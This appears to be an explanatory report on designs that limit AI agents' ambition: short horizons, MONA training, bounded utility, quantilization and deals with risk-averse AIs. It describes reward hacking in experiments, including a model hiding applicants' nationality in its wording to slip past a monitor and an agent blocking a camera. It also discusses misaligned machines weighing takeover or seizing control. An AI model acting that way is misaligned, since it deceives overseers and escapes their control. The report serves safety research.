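*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an early design that combines a short horizon with physical isolation. The agent works with a human operator in a sealed room and tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode. Anything the agent causes outside therefore happens too late to affect the reward it is maximising, so it gains nothing from power over the outside world.

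With a network connection, an agent might have time within one episode to take over a computer that controls its reward. Isolating the agent in a room delays every outside effect beyond its horizon, whatever its abilities, but it also means the agent can be useful only through what the operator learns from it. The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning that it applies only after the agent has learned enough about its world. Before then, the agent might wrongly believe that outside events affect its current reward, and act on that belief.

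Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control. They expect tests to miss this tendency in sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, so they propose that governments prohibit developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

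A law of this kind needs a way to identify agents that plan too far ahead. An agent's discount factor isn't enough, since an impatient agent may still pursue large distant rewards. Pitis's result also means that regulators couldn't infer the factor from the agent's choices alone, so they would have to examine how developers trained the agent. *Position* (2025) proposes a more visible measure, the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously. That measure would cover some harmless agents that do long, routine jobs, and it could miss an agent that needs only a few steps to do harm.

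### Training an agent on one step at a time

A designer can also shorten the horizon used in training while still asking the agent to do long tasks. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues developed such a method at Google DeepMind to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the rewards that follow, so an agent can learn to prepare a hack at one step and benefit from it later.

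MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) adjusts each action using only that step's reward, as if γ were zero. An overseer adds a score to that reward, based on how much the action seems likely to help later.

Suppose the bolt machine earns 1 for making a bolt now, and the overseer gives a score of 2 for building a collector. The machine builds the collector, although it gives later bolts no weight. MONA therefore doesn't stop an agent gathering resources, but it makes gathering that pays off only in later steps depend on what the overseer approves. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval score, but not later ones. The agent may still gain from misleading the overseer, or from seizing something that pays off within the same step.

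The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments.

- **Writing tests.** A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for valid, correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. Under MONA it earned less reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.
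- **Judging loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. Under MONA it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
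- **Pushing blocks.** An agent on a grid was supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. It could earn twice the reward by using one block to hide the hole from the camera and then pushing both in.

The third environment gives the most direct evidence about horizons, because the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval scores, the agent pushed in a single block as intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. Each extra step this takes subtracts 0.01 from the reward, but the second block adds 1, so an agent that optimises over the whole task gains if it needs fewer than 100 extra steps (calculated here).

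When the researchers added random errors to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without the hack, so a designer in this environment could choose a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the hack. That choice isn't always available, since some hacks are quicker than the work they replace.

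A longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher reward. In another example from the same work, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path with a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes a path with a total reward of −91. Looking further ahead is certain to help only if the agent looks all the way to the end.

MONA requires the overseer to judge a plan without seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden nationality signals returned because the agent had learned to influence the copy instead of its own later self. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer.

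The restriction that provides MONA's safety also limits its performance. If the overseer's scores reflect the value of following an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, and with perfect scores it finds the best policy. But it won't learn a good strategy that the overseer can't recognise. The researchers' example is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when the dangers of novel strategies were still limited.

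The results support short training horizons, but the experiments were small, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps each. Another test, in which pairs of agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce the stable collusion the researchers expected. Training on single steps also doesn't guarantee that an agent will care only about single steps. A language model that learns to predict one word at a time can write a coherent paragraph, and a model that acquired long-term aims elsewhere in its training might keep them.

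### A ceiling on utility

A designer who wants an agent to plan far ahead can limit how much it gains from success instead. Suppose the machine's utility from x units of energy is

1 − e^(−x/c).

Utility never reaches 1, and c sets how quickly it approaches 1. A machine with c units is 63% of the way to 1. There are 100 units in all, and the machine can either take 10 for certain or try to take all 100, with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of ending with nothing. The table, calculated for this report, shows which option it chooses.

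| c | Utility of 10 sure units | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice | Sure units as good as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.9 | Sure share | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.632 | 0.900 | Gamble | 23 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.569 | Gamble | 84 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0090 | Gamble | 90 |

The choice switches when c is about 4.3. At c = 10,000 the machine behaves nearly the same as one with linear utility, which would also require 90 sure units. All four machines have bounded utility, but a ceiling makes an agent cautious only if the ceiling's scale is small compared with what the agent can reach.

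The machine with c = 10,000 gambles when few resources are within reach, but the amount it can reach may change. If it finds a million units and has the same choice between a sure tenth and a 90% chance of everything, it takes the tenth, which now has a utility of 0.99995.

Salamon considers goals with a hard cap, such as having copies of a particular genome up to a maximum of n. If n is small, the agent prefers a certain trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it, because a trillionth is enough. If n is about as many copies as the universe can hold, it takes the 10% chance. If n is far larger, the agent may care mostly about unlikely theories of physics that would allow 10²⁰⁰ copies, and would then put all its resources into physics experiments. Having twice as much of the universe wouldn't make those experiments twice as likely to succeed, so this agent might again be cautious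 about gambling for resources.

Under the bounded function x/(x + 1,000), bolts in a distant galaxy could make a cautious machine willing to gamble. The exponential form avoids this problem. If the machine already has b units, each option's distance from the ceiling is multiplied by the same factor, e^(−b/c), so the ranking of options stays the same. Economists call this property constant absolute risk aversion.

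By the same reasoning, each further unit adds a little utility however many the machine already has, so it takes any unit that is free and safe. In the table, the machine with c = 1 settles for 10 units only because trying for more would put them at risk. It would still risk all 10 to get the other 90 if the chance of failure were below about one in 22,000 (calculated here).

### Gathering more to be certain

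Even a goal that needs only one unit can lead an agent to gather more. Suppose a machine gets a utility of 1 if at least one bolt exists at the end and 0 otherwise, and each bolt has an independent 10% chance of breaking before then. One bolt gives a 90% chance of success, two give 99% and three give 99.9%. The chance never reaches 100%, so another bolt always helps. The machine also gains from guarding the bolts and from building more sensors to check its count.

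A reader's comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought describes a machine that finishes its task and then uses up the world's resources to make sure it measured the result correctly. The comment recommends training machines to value each additional resource less than the last. That alone isn't enough to stop a machine gathering resources, because in the bolt example each extra bolt is already worth only a tenth as much as the one before, and the machine still keeps going if it gives up nothing to get more bolts.

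An agent stops gathering resources if gathering is dangerous enough. For example, each extra bolt might carry a small risk of ruin, such as the chance that people notice, shut the machine down and melt every bolt. The table, calculated for this report, shows how many bolts the machine makes with that risk.

| Risk of ruin from making each extra bolt | Bolts made |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 3 |
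| One in a million | 6 |
| One in a trillion | 12 |
| None | No limit |

The machine keeps gathering until the risk of gathering more outweighs the added certainty. Here it stops early because the bolts break independently. If one earthquake could destroy them all, more bolts in the same place wouldn't protect against it, and the machine would have reason to spread them out or prevent the earthquake.

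A short deadline leaves an agent less to gain from precautions. Suppose a machine has to keep one bolt, which has a one-in-a-million chance of being lost each day. If the bolt only has to last until tomorrow, no precaution can raise the chance of success by more than one in a million, so the machine would reject any precaution riskier than that. If the bolt has to last 1,000 years, it has a 31% chance of being lost, and the machine would accept up to a 31% risk of losing it immediately in order to make it completely safe afterward (calculated here). A bounded goal and a short horizon therefore limit resource gathering better together than either does alone, as long as the machine can't remove the remaining danger quickly and safely.

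### Agents that settle for good enough

These machines all maximise expected utility, so they keep improving their odds. A satisficer instead accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level. If it needs only a 99.9999% chance that at least one bolt survives, it can stop at six bolts even when having more would have no downside.

In a 2011 post called *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argued that this restraint is unreliable because a satisficer can often easily reach its required level by building a maximiser with the same goal or by becoming one. The title claims more than the argument needs, since a satisficer has no reason either to prefer this to other acceptable options or to avoid it. With c = 1 and a required level of 0.85, both the sure share and the attempt to take everything are acceptable, so the designer has to supply a further rule for choosing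 between them.

One such rule is quantilization. The agent starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the best few per cent. If it picks from the best 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was at first, so an action that people almost never take remains rare. But a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance per choice could become common for an agent that makes millions of choices. Farquhar and colleagues add that the range of actions and the percentage are hard to choose, and a reply on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

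### Paying a cautious machine to cooperate

An agent that prefers a sure share to a gamble may accept a deal. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that whether a machine attacks people depends on how it values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. If developers can't make machines robustly safe, he suggests giving the machines demands that people can satisfy with few resources, and credibly committing to meet them.

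Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AIs to have the exponential utility function above, applied to wealth in dollars with c = $100. Suppose a machine with goals its designers didn't intend has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. An offer worth about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. A machine with linear utility would require 98% of the universe (calculated here). With c = $1 million, the offer rises to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable if the machine's work were valuable enough.

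No offer works if the machine thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Forethought accepts this, and hopes to make deals with weaker machines that could help align stronger ones. Salamon described the same limits in her talk, where she said that people don't need to bargain with a machine much weaker than they are, nor does a powerful enough machine need to bargain with them. A ceiling on an agent's goals therefore restrains it most while its rebellion could still fail.

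The ceiling can also be so low that the machine prefers a small, nearly certain theft to a larger, less certain wage. If it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal for a 99% chance of $10, it cooperates when c = $100 but steals when c is below about $14 (calculated here).

Impatience makes wages less effective too. Providing $394 of present value takes a wage of about 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10% a year, but about $39 a day at a rate of 10% a day (this report's calculation). Impatience may do little to reduce the appeal of rebellion, because a vast prize can be worth far more than c even after heavy discounting. A designer who adds a short horizon to a ceiling may therefore have to pay more for cooperation, or pay sooner.

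Exponential utility is bounded above but not below, so possible losses can dominate a machine's choices. Forethought gives the example of a machine with c = 100 whose utility rises with blue paperclips and falls with red ones. It would give up an almost certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. This is a version of Pascal's mugging that involves a threatened loss instead of a promised gain. Such a machine might seize control to prevent a disaster.

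Forethought replies that the machine could use its payment to soften a disaster, which it values almost as much as preventing one. In Forethought's example, the risk of disaster is 20% if the machine cooperates and 10% if it rebels. The machine still cooperates, because its payment reduces the chance of a disaster it can do nothing about to 9.8%. This answer works only if the machine can still receive and spend its payment when the disaster happens. It also leaves open how the machine would respond to ever larger threats. A lower bound on the utility function would limit the influence of such threats, but the machine's preferences would then no longer have the exact exponential form.

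Forethought argues that these odd preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit them with the usual cycles of trades. This is its answer to the worry that a clever machine might reason its way out of them. Repeating gambles doesn't undermine the preferences either, because an agent with exponential utility that rejects each of a set of independent gambles also rejects the whole set. Many copies of the agent therefore have no reason to agree to gamble together.

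### Training models to avoid risk

Researchers have begun to test whether they can give language models preferences like these. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the exponential formula with c = $100. They trained four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. The training used open-ended situations, while the main tests offered a choice between gambles with stated probabilities.

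Google's two Gemma models learned to choose almost as they did with the description in view, but Alibaba's two Qwen models improved much less. The order reversed when the researchers disguised the choice, for example by putting it inside a larger task or replacing the probabilities with words. The best-trained versions of the two Qwen models then made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original type of question. For the Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better.

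Some of this caution was excessive. The larger Gemma model avoided the gamble on every question that tested whether it would take a favourable one. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, though the researchers hadn't trained them to. If that preference is real, it would raise the wage needed to keep such a model cooperative. The models' measured inclination to seek power changed only slightly.

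All these choices were hypothetical. Dhoot and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, caution learned at low stakes partly carried over to astronomical stakes. Forethought acknowledges the wide gap between a gamble for $100,000 and an actual opportunity to take over the world, and points out that other alignment methods face the same gap.

Some models already become more cautious as the stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and 15% at $10 million, while Claude Sonnet 5's figure rose from 10% to 24%. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. The pattern may come from human examples in the training data or from later training to be cautious.

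This is far less caution than Forethought recommends. With c = $100, a machine would take a sure $70 over a coin flip for $10 million. A machine that would give up 15% of that coin flip's expected value for certainty would have a c of about $16 million if its utility were exponential, and people would have to offer it about $65 million in the 50% against 51% example. The last two figures were calculated for this report.

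A developer can't measure such a ceiling with small-stakes tests, because the machine would behave almost the same as one with no ceiling. For example, a machine with c = $1 million is almost neutral about gambles of $1,000, and is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001.
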